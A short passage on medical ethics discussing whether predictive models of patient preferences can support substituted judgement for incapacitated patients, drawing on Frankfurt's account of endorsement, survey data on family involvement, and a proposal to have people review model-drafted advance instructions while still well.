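*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides substituted judgement into working out what the patient would have decided and the ethical claim that others should act on it. Data on S can help only with the first part, so even an accurate prediction leaves the second open. She might have wanted her husband to decide, whatever a model predicted. But in one survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know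 what patients want.

On Frankfurt's account, S can't make the prediction her own, because she can no longer endorse anything. Two of the critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggested using the model earlier, to draft instructions that a person could correct and approve while still well. The instructions would then be the person's own decision rather than a guess about it. But the person would need to read the draft closely, ideally with the dated statements each line is based on, because most of the Swedish voters defended positions that someone else had filled in, even with their answers in front of them.
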